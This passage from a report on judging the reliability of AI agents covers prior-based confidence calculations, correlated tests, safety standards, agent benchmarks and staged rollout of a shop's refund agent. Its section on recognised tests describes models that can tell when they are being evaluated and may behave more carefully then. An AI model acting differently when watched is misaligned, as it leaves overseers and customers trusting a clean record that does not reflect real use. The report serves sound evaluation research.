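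| Prior confidence that the vehicle is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 94% | 18 million |
| 95% | none |

As the last row shows, a company that starts with 95 per cent confidence needs no driving to reach that level. One that starts at 90 per cent needs 69 million miles to gain the other five percentage points. For a starting confidence below about 49 per cent, CBI requires more driving than RAND's method did. CBI's 95 per cent, unlike RAND's, is the probability that this vehicle is safe enough, given the stated prior belief.

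However far the cars drive, CBI also can't give the company any confidence in a rate below ε, because the assessor stated no belief about lower rates.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated the miles needed to support a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one fatal event. The figure is 1.15 billion miles with a uniform prior and 3.88 billion with CBI, even at 90 per cent prior confidence. The worst prior after a death is one in which a vehicle that met its target would be almost perfect, with one death in 10^15 miles, so the death is strong evidence that the vehicle missed the target.

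### What could justify 90 per cent

Since the result depends mostly on the prior, the company has to explain where its 90 per cent comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be as good as their engineers believed.

If k earlier systems all met their targets, Laplace's rule of succession, an old rule of thumb, gives the next one a probability of (k + 1)/(k + 2) of meeting its own, so reaching 90 per cent takes eight earlier systems. A supplier of refund agents would therefore need eight comparable predecessors, each with evidence of a pfd below 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, each would need about 30,000 checked requests without a failure. Few suppliers of language models can have eight predecessors that are both well measured and similar enough to count.

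The ordinary software around the model is a more promising source. Zhao and colleagues point out that a driverless car can carry a separate safety system with a simple task, such as bringing the car to a safe stop. Engineers can build this system without machine learning and verify it by established methods. The shop's $200 limit is the same kind of device. A programmer can test it exhaustively, which justifies a strong prior that the shop will never pay out $5,000 by mistake. Those tests don't show whether a customer who received $80 was owed $60, because the limit doesn't apply the refund policy.

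Even a well-verified safety system depends on what the learned part passes to it. Suppose the shop adds a check that compares each refund with the price of the order, and the agent supplies the order number. If an updated model starts to confuse order numbers, the check will compare refunds with the wrong orders and catch fewer mistakes, even though its code is still correct.

Assessors must rely on judgement for the learned part. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) lists the evidence they could weigh: independent tests, robustness analyses, the rigour of development and experience with comparable systems. Formal interview methods can turn such judgements into probabilities, as they did for American nuclear risk assessments. These methods let others inspect a judgement but can't ensure that it is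 correct. If several values of the prior are defensible, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating with all of them. In the table, lowering the prior from 90 to 80 per cent more than doubles the miles needed.

An expert may reasonably believe that a small, formally verified program has no faults, but nobody can plausibly believe this about a refund agent built on a language model. Bishop and colleagues show that when an expert holds this belief about a program, operation without failures can raise confidence that it is fault-free arbitrarily close to certainty. They think experts find it easier to believe that a program has no faults than that a complex, faulty program fails extremely rarely.

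### When clean tests lower confidence

The calculations so far assume that demands succeed or fail independently. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, asked what happens if the assessor slightly doubts this assumption. They added a second unknown, the probability that one failure is followed by another. If it exceeds the probability of failure on demand (pfd), failures cluster. At the extreme, the tests either all succeed or all fail.

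In their baseline example, the requirement is a pfd of 1 in 10,000, and the assessor starts with 75 per cent confidence that it is below 1 in 100,000. If the assessor is sure of independence, every clean test raises confidence. If the assessor has some doubt about independence, confidence rises at first, then falls towards zero as clean tests accumulate.

A small calculation with the worst prior shows why. If that prior gives a 1 in 1,000 probability that the tests are perfectly correlated and the pfd is just above the requirement, confidence in the requirement is 99.6 per cent after 100,000 clean tests. After a million clean tests, it drops to about 3 per cent, because an agent that fails independently once in 100,000 demands has only a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing them all, whereas perfectly correlated tests almost always come out clean together, however many there are.

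In another example, Salako and Zhao looked for the lowest probability of failure on demand that 100,000 failure-free tests could support with 99 per cent confidence. If the test outcomes are independent, the bound is 4.7 in 100,000. A prior probability of only 0.35 per cent that failures cluster raises it to 1 in 10.

A real assessor who saw a million clean tests would probably conclude that the agent was better than expected. CBI leaves out that possibility because the stated belief doesn't include it. But the pessimistic explanation matches some ordinary problems, such as easy test cases or a checker that shares the agent's mistakes. The shop would learn more from giving the checker some refunds known to be wrong than from running more tests of the same kind.

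A few scattered failures can even help, because they show that the tests don't all succeed or fail together and that the checker can detect at least some failures. Later clean tests are then evidence of reliability again. The problem also disappears if the program might have no faults, since a fault-free program can pass any number of tests. This reasoning applies to a nuclear protection system simple enough to be free of faults, but not to a language model.

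### What a failure log leaves out

A log may record that the refund agent failed without recording whether it overpaid a customer or wrongly refused a refund. Salako and Muhammad studied how such gaps affect CBI. Their example is a driverless car's monitor, which allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a danger.

As long as the monitor has no failures, assessors need the same number of decisions to reach 95 per cent confidence whether their logs are detailed or coarse.

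Suppose the monitor fails once, after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor whose log records only that a failure occurred needs about 10 billion more correct decisions to return to 95 per cent, while an assessor who knows the type of failure needs about 10 trillion. If the second assessor also can't rule out that a good monitor would never fail in this way, no number of correct decisions is enough.

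Better information makes the task harder because an assessor who knows the monitor missed a danger can consider a sceptical possibility. A monitor that met its target might raise occasional false alarms but almost never miss a danger. If so, one missed danger is strong evidence that the monitor didn't meet its target. The coarse log combines the two kinds of failure, so the calculation can't account for this possibility. The method still finds the worst prior for the data it receives, but the answer can be far too optimistic given what actually happened.

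Salako and Muhammad propose a method for logs that don't show the type of every failure and can't be corrected. The assessor calculates the result for every combination of failure types that fits the log and keeps the lowest confidence. With two failures of unknown type, the possible combinations are two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each.

The infinite requirement comes from an extreme prior, and few shops would give up on an agent after one wrongful refusal. A shop that records the type of each failure from the first day can choose its method of analysis later, and keeping the record takes little work while failures are rare.

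### From one version to the next

Under Littlewood's strict rule, a program's earlier record no longer counts once the program is changed. Zhao and colleagues asked how much of that record an assessor could keep by also stating how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old.

In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95 per cent confidence under the 90 per cent prior. To claim the same for the new version, the company needs the following:

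| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

The last figure is more than double the 69 million that the old version needed with no earlier record to draw on. At 80 per cent, the worst prior gives a 70 per cent chance that both versions meet the target, a 10 per cent chance that both fall just short of the requirement, and a 20 per cent chance that the old version was almost perfect and the new one falls just short. The old version's clean record makes it unlikely that both fall short, but it can't count against the third possibility, in which the old version was almost perfect. Beyond a certain point, more clean miles by the old version even make that possibility more likely.

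An assessor could ignore the old version and judge the new one afresh. This takes only 69 million miles, but the assessor must start with 90 per cent confidence in the new version, based on separate evidence. Believing that the new version is probably no worse than the old one is a weaker starting point.

For an update to a language model, 99 per cent confidence is hard to reach. By Laplace's rule, the supplier would need 98 earlier updates, none of which made the failure in question more common. At one update a month, that takes more than eight years. Rerunning a fixed set of test cases can miss a large increase in failures. If the new version passes 3,000 cases, the rule of three puts its pfd below 1 in 1,000 on cases like those, but the old version may have had a pfd of 1 in 50,000. A small change to ordinary code gives a better reason to believe that nothing else got worse, because a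 programmer can trace the change through the program.

The same calculation applies when a system moves to new conditions. If a company takes a car with a clean record in one city to another, the record from the first city is treated like the old version's record. An agent's record from November is treated the same way when the agent is used in January.

### Aviation, nuclear power and IEC 61508

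Civil aviation still judges software by its development process instead of a failure rate, as it did when Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes the industry's standard, DO-178C, which states that developing software to a given level doesn't imply a failure rate, and that the available prediction methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

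Daniels and Tudor defend this position with examples of software that passes every test until it fails. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and then fail on 29 February 2020. Running a million copies for an hour each wouldn't reveal the fault either. These examples are a sound warning about records that omit part of the operational profile, as the supplier's 90 days omitted January, but a weaker argument against using probability. Bishop and colleagues reply to such objections that although a program may always fail on the same inputs, nobody knows in advance which inputs those are or when they will arrive.

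Not all aviation authorities think that process is enough. Daniels and Tudor report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency won't rely on it alone to prevent one shared error from disabling all of an aircraft's flight controls. The agency favours separately developed versions of the software, even though Knight and Leveson's experiment found that such versions share mistakes.

Under principles reissued in 2006, British nuclear regulators expect two kinds of evidence for software. The first is sound production, with specific remedies for any weakness in the process. The second is separate "confidence-building", in which a team independent of the supplier checks the finished program and someone independent assesses the tests. A British defence standard had earlier recommended such a "two-legged" argument. If each leg has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and the two go wrong independently,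 the chance that both are wrong is only 1 per cent. That calculation doesn't hold if two teams work from the same mistaken specification, because their errors are then not independent.

When experts wouldn't support the original claim for the protection software at the Sizewell B power station, the assessors re-examined the whole plant, according to Bishop and colleagues. They found that they could make a stronger claim for a simpler hardware backup system, which helped to make a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 1,000 enough for the software. After the station was licensed, statistically representative tests supported that figure with high confidence. The judgement from before release held up, although nobody had quantified the assessors' confidence in it.

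IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, comes closest to the rule of three. Its Annex D gives the number of clean demands or hours that software already in use needs for each safety integrity level. For the highest level, where the pfd lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, the table that Daniels and Tudor reproduce requires 300,000 clean demands at 95 per cent confidence. Ladkin (2015) arrives at 30,000 for the same level in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*. The figures differ because the annex requires evidence for the better end of the band, while Ladkin's figure is enough to get just inside it. Engineers who quote "the IEC 61508 requirement" can therefore differ by a factor of ten. The annex is guidance and not a binding part of the standard.

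Calculating the numbers is also easier than meeting the conditions for using them. Ladkin requires that future inputs follow the same distribution as past ones, that someone has detected every failure, and that the chance of failure doesn't depend on what the software did before. An unnoticed dependency can invalidate a record that looks complete. In one assessment, the developer was certain that a program didn't depend on satellite positioning, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer.

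### What carries over to language models

Aviation's approach transfers least well because it relies on engineers connecting each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and a language model has no lines of code for "refuse a refund after 90 days". The shop can still require those connections for the payment limit, the order lookup and the rest of the conventional software.

Some language models fit the conditions behind IEC 61508 well. Ladkin observes that software often qualifies if it returns to a fixed starting state after each use. A refund agent does this if its weights and instructions stay the same and it begins every case with an empty conversation. If the agent keeps notes from one case to the next, it no longer returns to a fixed state, and an error in the notes can spoil many later cases.

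The condition on inputs is harder to meet. Ladkin argues that an operating system almost never receives the same full sequence of inputs twice, so nobody could show that past and future use match. Customers' messages are just as varied. But requiring an identical sequence seems stricter than the statistics require. Pollsters don't need to interview the same people again, and the shop needs only a random sample from a stable population of requests. Detecting every failure remains the most difficult condition for a system whose mistakes often look like good answers.

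Sizewell B may offer the shop the most useful lesson, which is to claim no more for the model than its tests support, perhaps a pfd of 1 in 1,000, and to use simple software to limit the harm from the remaining failures. This works for refunds because a program can check the amount of a payment against the $200 limit, but an agent that gives medical advice has no equivalent limit.

Engineers combine all this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, show how such a case could change as a learned system operates. They tested the method in simulation on software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. Each claim in the case receives values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. Before release, the detector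 found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gave a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. The researchers then raised the uncertainty because they didn't fully trust the data. During operation, a monitor counts the video frames in which the detector misses too large a share of nearby cones. Periods without such frames increase belief in the claim, and each such frame immediately moves some of the belief to disbelief.

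The researchers chose a non-Bayesian update rule because they wanted a quick reaction to danger more than an exact probability. This makes the rule's output hard to interpret as reliability. The starting belief of 0.956 is essentially the share of cones that the detector found, and it would be the same whether the car needed to find 90 per cent of cones or 99.9 per cent.

The cone detector also has a far simpler task than a language model, and the simulator supplies the position of every cone. For the refund agent, the shop would have to establish the right answers itself. If it checked 100 requests a day against a limit of one failure in 1,000, a single failure would make that day's failure rate 1 per cent, ten times the limit. Even if an agent exactly met the requirement, its daily failure rate would exceed the limit about once every ten days.

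## Controlled tests before release: repeated runs, altered conditions and rare failures

Before release, much of the confidence in a refund agent has to come from the supplier's own tests. The supplier usually runs the agent on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and reports the share it gets right. This average shows how often the agent fails, but not which tasks it fails on or whether it would fail on them again.

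### Two agents that succeed 90 per cent of the time

Suppose two agents both get 90 per cent of the supplier's test requests right. The first has a 10 per cent chance of failing each time it handles any request. The second always fails on the tenth of requests that involve a voucher and never fails on the others. If the supplier runs every request eight times, the first agent passes all eight runs on 0.9^8, or 43 per cent, of the requests, while the second does so on 90 per cent.

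Researchers call this measure pass^k, where k is the number of runs. If p_t is the chance of success on task t and there are T tasks,

pass^k = (p_1^k + p_2^k + … + p_T^k) / T.

The better-known pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. The first agent scores almost 100 per cent on this measure over eight attempts and the second still scores 90 per cent, so the ranking reverses. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test eight drafts and keep one that works, but it doesn't suit refunds, because the shop pays out on the first attempt.

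Pass^k is not reliability in NIST's sense either, because it concerns the same request repeated, and a shop receives different requests from different customers. Over eight randomly drawn requests, both agents have the same 43 per cent chance of no failure. But once somebody notices the second agent's problem with vouchers, the shop can send those requests to an employee and the agent handles the rest perfectly, whereas no such rule would help the first agent.

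Some recent agents look more like the second. Toloka, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers, ran 18 models on routine office tasks for *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all five runs on 52 per cent of tasks, and the most generous scoring raised that to only about 60 per cent. If it had a 60 per cent chance of passing each run on every task, it would pass all five runs on only about 8 per cent of tasks. So most of its failures must recur on the same tasks. Toloka has a commercial interest in finding such problems, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

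A run can also end with the right answer and still do damage. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, would count a set of runs as successful only if every run also leaves stored data correct and has no side effects. By that rule, an agent fails if it refunds the right $60 but also cancels the customer's next order.

### Twelve measures and fifteen models

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of this kind so far. It derives twelve measures for AI agents, in four groups, from a review of how aviation, nuclear power and other industries judge reliability.

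| Group | Measures | How the researchers tested them |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same kinds of action, same order of actions, same use of resources | Five runs of every task |
| Robustness | Tolerance of faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Reruns with each kind of change |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | The agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
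| Safety | Compliance with rules, harm when it breaks them | A language model reads the record of each run |

They applied these to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. One benchmark was GAIA, with 165 questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. The other was τ-bench, in which the agent deals with a simulated airline customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

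For outcome consistency, let p̂_t be the share of runs in which the agent succeeds on task t. The score is the average over all tasks of

(2p̂_t − 1)².

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and (1.2 − 1)², or 0.04, if the agent succeeds in three runs out of five. The two 90 per cent agents would score 0.64 and 1 if the supplier knew their exact success rates.

Fault robustness is the agent's accuracy when its tools sometimes break, divided by its ordinary accuracy and capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 90 to 81 per cent scores 0.9. The scores for changed formats and reworded instructions work the same way.

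The Brier score compares the agent's stated confidence c, between 0 and 1, with the outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the average squared gap from 1, so that higher is better:

1 − average of (c − y)².

An agent that claims 95 per cent confidence loses 0.0025 on a task it gets right and 0.9025 on one it gets wrong.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. The researchers excluded safety because a rare catastrophe would barely change the average.

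### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. For example, AI Productivity reported GAIA results for two models from an earlier edition of the study. GPT-4 Turbo, from 2024, had 20 per cent accuracy and a reliability of 0.757, while Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had 71.5 per cent and 0.816. The researchers have since corrected a mistake in how the preprint calculated outcome consistency, so the exact values may have changed.

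Calibration, the match between average confidence and average success, improved markedly in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Most models handled broken tools well, but some did much worse when the researchers reworded a request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Princeton's *Key Findings*, the research group's own summary, reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model.

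The profile of a single model is more useful to a shop than these trends. According to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, GPT-5.2 completed 60.3 per cent of the airline tasks and had an overall reliability of 0.81. Its outcome consistency was 0.795, its fault robustness 1.000, its robustness to rewording 0.872 and its Brier score 0.695. Its discrimination was 0.567, which means that in a random pair of one success and one failure, the model was more confident about the success only 57 per cent of the time. A shop could hardly use that confidence to decide which refunds an employee should check.

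GPT-5.2 broke a rule in 5.1% of runs, and the average severity of those violations was 0.625, on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a high one as 1. Its safety score was still 0.968, because the score is 1 minus the share of runs with a violation (0.051) times the average severity. For all the models, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

### Do the measures hold up?

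Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists every score for the 15 agents, which makes it possible to check how much the conclusions depend on the formulas. Four of them, identified here by their accuracy, show the main difficulty:

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Brier score | Robustness to rewording | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 68.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
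| 25.7% | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The agent that fails seven tasks in eight is exactly as consistent as the one that succeeds on four in five, and an agent with 25.7 per cent accuracy comes within three hundredths of the highest reliability score. Rabanser and colleagues intended this, since they wanted measures that don't just repeat accuracy. They also say they are offering something to measure now, not redefining reliability, because nobody has yet specified the failure rules and operational profiles that the classical definition needs. But an agent that fails three tasks in four does not "perform as required", so the 0.82 score is not reliability in NIST's sense and is only useful alongside the accuracy figure.

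Running each task only five times also makes agents look more consistent than they are. A task on which the agent effectively tosses a coin should score 0, but five tosses rarely split evenly enough, so the expected score is 0.2. An agent that tossed a coin on a fifth of the tasks and always gave the same result on the others would average 0.84, which equals the best score in the table.

The Brier score has a similar problem of scale. An agent that always states 50 per cent confidence scores 0.75 whatever its accuracy, and 10 of the 15 agents scored less than that on GAIA. An agent that always stated its own average accuracy would score higher still, and only two of the 15 clearly beat that. This supports the researchers' view that agents assess their own work poorly. Part of any rise in the score also comes from accuracy alone, because outcomes become easier to predict as an agent's accuracy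 approaches 100 per cent.

The scores for fault robustness are probably too high. The researchers inject a fault into 20 per cent of calls to tools, but in their published pseudocode the test software then retries up to three times, with a 30, 50 and 70 per cent chance of recovery. The agent would therefore see an error in only about 2 per cent of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). Ten of the 15 agents score a perfect 1.00 on this measure, which may be more because the test is mild than because the agents are robust.

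The weights are also questionable. The Brier score makes up a third of the overall score and outcome consistency only a ninth, the same as resource use. A shop that never asks the agent for its confidence would want nearly the reverse weights. If you average only outcome consistency, the Brier score and robustness to rewording, the GAIA leader falls to fourth. The rest of the order changes little, and the weakest agents are still the weakest.

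The headline finding is weaker as a comparison of how fast reliability and accuracy improve. Across the 15 agents, overall reliability is about 0.02 higher for every 10 additional percentage points of accuracy, with a correlation of about 0.76. But overall reliability is an average, and several of the measures in it have almost no room left to improve, so its slow rise doesn't show that reliability is hard to improve. Outcome consistency provides stronger evidence because the best agents still have room to improve on it but haven't done so.

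Later work uses the same measures but doesn't always combine them into a single score. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium from September, adopts the formulas for consistency and robustness. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), from October, uses much the same list but keeps the results separate, and the assessor sets a minimum for each before the runs begin. That seems better for a shop, because steady computing costs can't make up for wrong refunds.

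These tests can expose an unreliable agent, but they can't show that a good one fails less than once in a hundred. If failures recur on the same tasks, the 130 runs on the 26 airline tasks provide only 26 independent observations. Even for an agent that passed every run, the 95 per cent upper bound on its pfd would then be about 11 per cent. For GAIA's 165 tasks, it would be about 2 per cent.

### Longer tasks and the 80 per cent horizon

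A refund takes an employee a few minutes. A better-known measure for longer jobs is the time horizon, which the research organisation METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the time people took. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success, and the 80 per cent horizon is the shorter length at which it gives an 80 per cent chance.

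News reports usually cite the 50 per cent time horizon. METR (2026) put it at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 after revising its tasks. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that such models fail.

Nobody would deploy an unsupervised agent that fails half the time, so the question is how fast the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. The simplest model assumes a constant chance of failure for every minute of human work that the task contains. Success on a task of length t then has probability exp(−λt), the reliability formula again. This equals 0.5 at t = ln 2/λ and 0.8 at t = ln 1.25/λ. The ratio of the two horizons is

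ln 1.25 / ln 2 = 0.223 / 0.693 = 0.32.

METR's estimates from 2025 come out lower:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 162 minutes | 32 minutes | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |

Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes; with a constant failure rate, it would have been 93 minutes. The model fails more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than it would with a constant failure rate.

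The most likely explanation is that length is only part of what makes a task hard. Suppose each task has its own constant failure rate, and these rates follow an exponential distribution. The average chance of success at length t is then h/(h + t), where h is the 50 per cent horizon. Littlewood and Strigini derived the same formula for a system with an unknown failure rate. It gives a ratio of 0.25, which matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. A lower ratio suggests that the tasks' failure rates vary even more, with some short tasks that the model can't do and some long ones that it can do easily. Noise may partly explain the very low ratio for Claude Opus 4.5, since METR's 95 per cent interval for its 50 per cent horizon ran from under two hours to more than twenty.

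The choice of statistical model matters much more at the success rates a business would want. If Claude Opus 4.5 failed at a constant rate, its 50 per cent horizon would imply 99 per cent success on tasks of about four minutes. The curve that fits METR's two figures implies 99 per cent success only on tasks of about seven seconds. Neither estimate is very reliable, because both lie far from the data. But the gap between them shows that nobody can work out a 99 per cent horizon from the 50 per cent one, so it has to be measured on many short tasks.

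METR's minutes also measure how long different tasks take humans, so the ratio doesn't show whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as a single job goes on. The main suite consists of software and research tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other fields because AI ability varies so much between types of task.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

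A supplier may run 1,000 test requests and then serve a million customers. If the test produces no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but it doesn't predict how many failures will follow. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues tried to predict this by extracting more information from each test.

The researchers estimate the probability that a query will lead to the bad behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability, instead of recording whether it did so once. For a specific output, they can calculate this directly from the model's word-by-word probabilities, even if it is one in a hundred million. Otherwise, they sample many answers to the same query. These estimates can show which queries are most likely to cause a failure even when the test produces none.

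The forecast uses only p_max, the highest elicitation probability among n queries. As n grows, p_max rises, because a larger set is more likely to include an especially troublesome query. Extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records, suggests that the logarithm of −ln p_max should fall in a straight line against the logarithm of n. The researchers fit this line to the highest probabilities in a small sample and extend it to larger n.

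Take some invented figures for the refund agent and a serious mistake, such as paying a refund to a stranger. Among 100 test requests, the most dangerous has a 1 in 100 million chance of causing the mistake, so −ln p_max is 18.4. Among 1,000 it has a 1 in a million chance, and −ln p_max is 13.8, a quarter less. If every tenfold increase takes off another quarter, the forecast is:

| Number of requests | −ln p_max | Chance of the mistake on the most dangerous request |
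|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.4 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 10.4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 7.8 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 5.8 | 1 in 340 |

Someone who ran each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts predicted several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

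The extrapolation assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones and that the line stays straight. It can fail if a rare kind of request behaves differently from the others. Suppose one request in 50,000 comes from somebody who has bought a gift set with two vouchers, and the agent always gets these wrong. A test of 1,000 requests has a 98 per cent chance of including none of them, and the other requests show no sign of the problem. Attackers also violate the first assumption, because they search for the worst request instead of drawing one at random. Butler and Finelli's line through six bug repairs had the same weakness, although Jones and colleagues could at least check theirs against larger samples.

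So the method works better as a warning than as a guarantee. If it predicts a serious mistake within a million requests, the supplier has good reason to fix the agent before release, but a prediction of no mistakes covers only the kinds of request in the sample. The method is also harder to apply to an agent that takes dozens of steps, because no single output represents the failure and each sample takes a lot of computation.

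### NIST's guidance on benchmarks

NIST has begun to write guidance for such tests. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, and invited comments until 31 March 2026. The draft is voluntary and covers three stages: setting the aims and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

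Rabanser's group replied on the last day with Princeton's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). It objects that the draft concentrates on capability and neglects the reliability that NIST's own framework calls for. The draft presents the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The group wants repeated runs to be a basic requirement, along with reworded prompts, injected faults and a report of the worst outcomes. A company that wants to make a claim about reliability has a strong reason to repeat runs, because otherwise it can't tell the two 90 per cent agents apart.

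*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues), published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes two meanings of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the model's success rate on the questions in the test. Generalised accuracy is its success rate on the wider population of questions that the test is supposed to represent.

Suppose the supplier runs each of the two 90 per cent agents eight times on each of 100 requests. For the agent that fails at random, all 800 results are independent, and the 95 per cent margin of error is about 2 percentage points for both benchmark and generalised accuracy. The agent that fails on vouchers would give the same results on further runs, so its benchmark accuracy has no margin of error. But its generalised accuracy rests on only 100 independent observations and has a margin of about 6 points. If the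 supplier treated all 800 of this agent's results as independent, it would calculate a margin about a third of that size.

Keller and colleagues recommend generalised linear mixed models, which estimate both sources of variation together. In such a model, the log-odds of success on a question depend on the AI system's ability and the question's difficulty, and the difficulties are random draws from a common distribution. They tried this on 22 language models and three popular benchmarks. NIST reports that the approach can measure uncertainty more efficiently than simple averages and shows which questions are hard. Both benefits require the model to fit the data, and no statistical model can correct for questions that differ from what customers ask.

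### Wrong tasks, wrong answers and recognised tests

Benchmarks seldom match an operational profile. If the supplier tested the refund agent on equal numbers of whole orders, part orders and disputed goods, it would measure a pfd of about 0.004, four times the shop's figure for an ordinary month. If the supplier reports results for each kind of request separately, the shop can correct for this by weighting them to match its own mix of requests, though it can't correct for kinds that the test leaves out.

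Errors in the answer key limit what a test can measure, just as disagreements between human judges do. Rabanser and colleagues compared all 50 airline tasks with the 26 sound ones. Accuracy was much higher on the sound tasks, and calibration improved most of all, because a faulty key makes a correct and confident agent look overconfident. Errors can also make an agent look better than it is. Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* records that the group withdrew one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's instructions included examples from the test.

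Some models can also recognise that they are in a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were from tests. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the real test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it. But if it is more careful when it detects a test, its clean record covers only the times when it is being careful, and repeating the test won't reveal the difference.

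Suppose an agent passes 3,000 test requests but recognises 80 per cent of them as tests. Only the other 600 are evidence of how it treats customers, so the upper bound on its pfd rises from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. In practice, the supplier doesn't know what share of tests the agent recognises, and may not be able to find out by asking it. The supplier can make tests harder to recognise by replaying real requests, with their typing errors and missing order numbers, through a copy of the shop's own software. A replay can't show how customers would have responded to the new agent's replies, so it works best for requests that the agent can settle in a single reply.

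## Staged deployment: widening use as the record grows

A replay can't show how customers would respond to the refund agent, so the agent eventually has to deal with real ones. In a staged deployment, the shop gives it a few customers first and adds more as its record grows. A small stage limits the harm a bad agent can do, but it produces little evidence. Before relying on a good result, the shop therefore needs to work out which problems each stage could reveal.

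### Five stages

Suppose the shop wants to replace its present agent, which has a pfd of 0.001, with a new version. For each stage it should write down in advance an entry condition, which the record so far must meet, a stopping rule, which ends the stage early, and a way back to the old arrangement. With invented thresholds, the plan might look like this:

| Stage | Entry condition | Stopping rule | Way back |
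|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen run beside the old version, four weeks | No failure in 3,000 test requests | The new version tries to pay a stranger | Switch the new version off |
| Canary release to 5% of customers, 10 days | Where the versions disagreed, the new one was wrong no more often than the old | Third failure | Return these customers to the old version |
| Randomised comparison, half the customers on each version, seven weeks | At most two failures in the canary release | The new version's failure rate crosses a threshold set in advance | Return these customers to the old version and correct wrong payments |
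| All customers, but an employee approves payments above $50, one month | Any rise in the pfd is below a margin set in advance | Employees reject more than an agreed share of payments | Employees take over the affected requests |
| General release | A month of checks within the limits, Monday mornings included | The same limits, for as long as the agent runs | Restart the old version, which the shop has kept ready |

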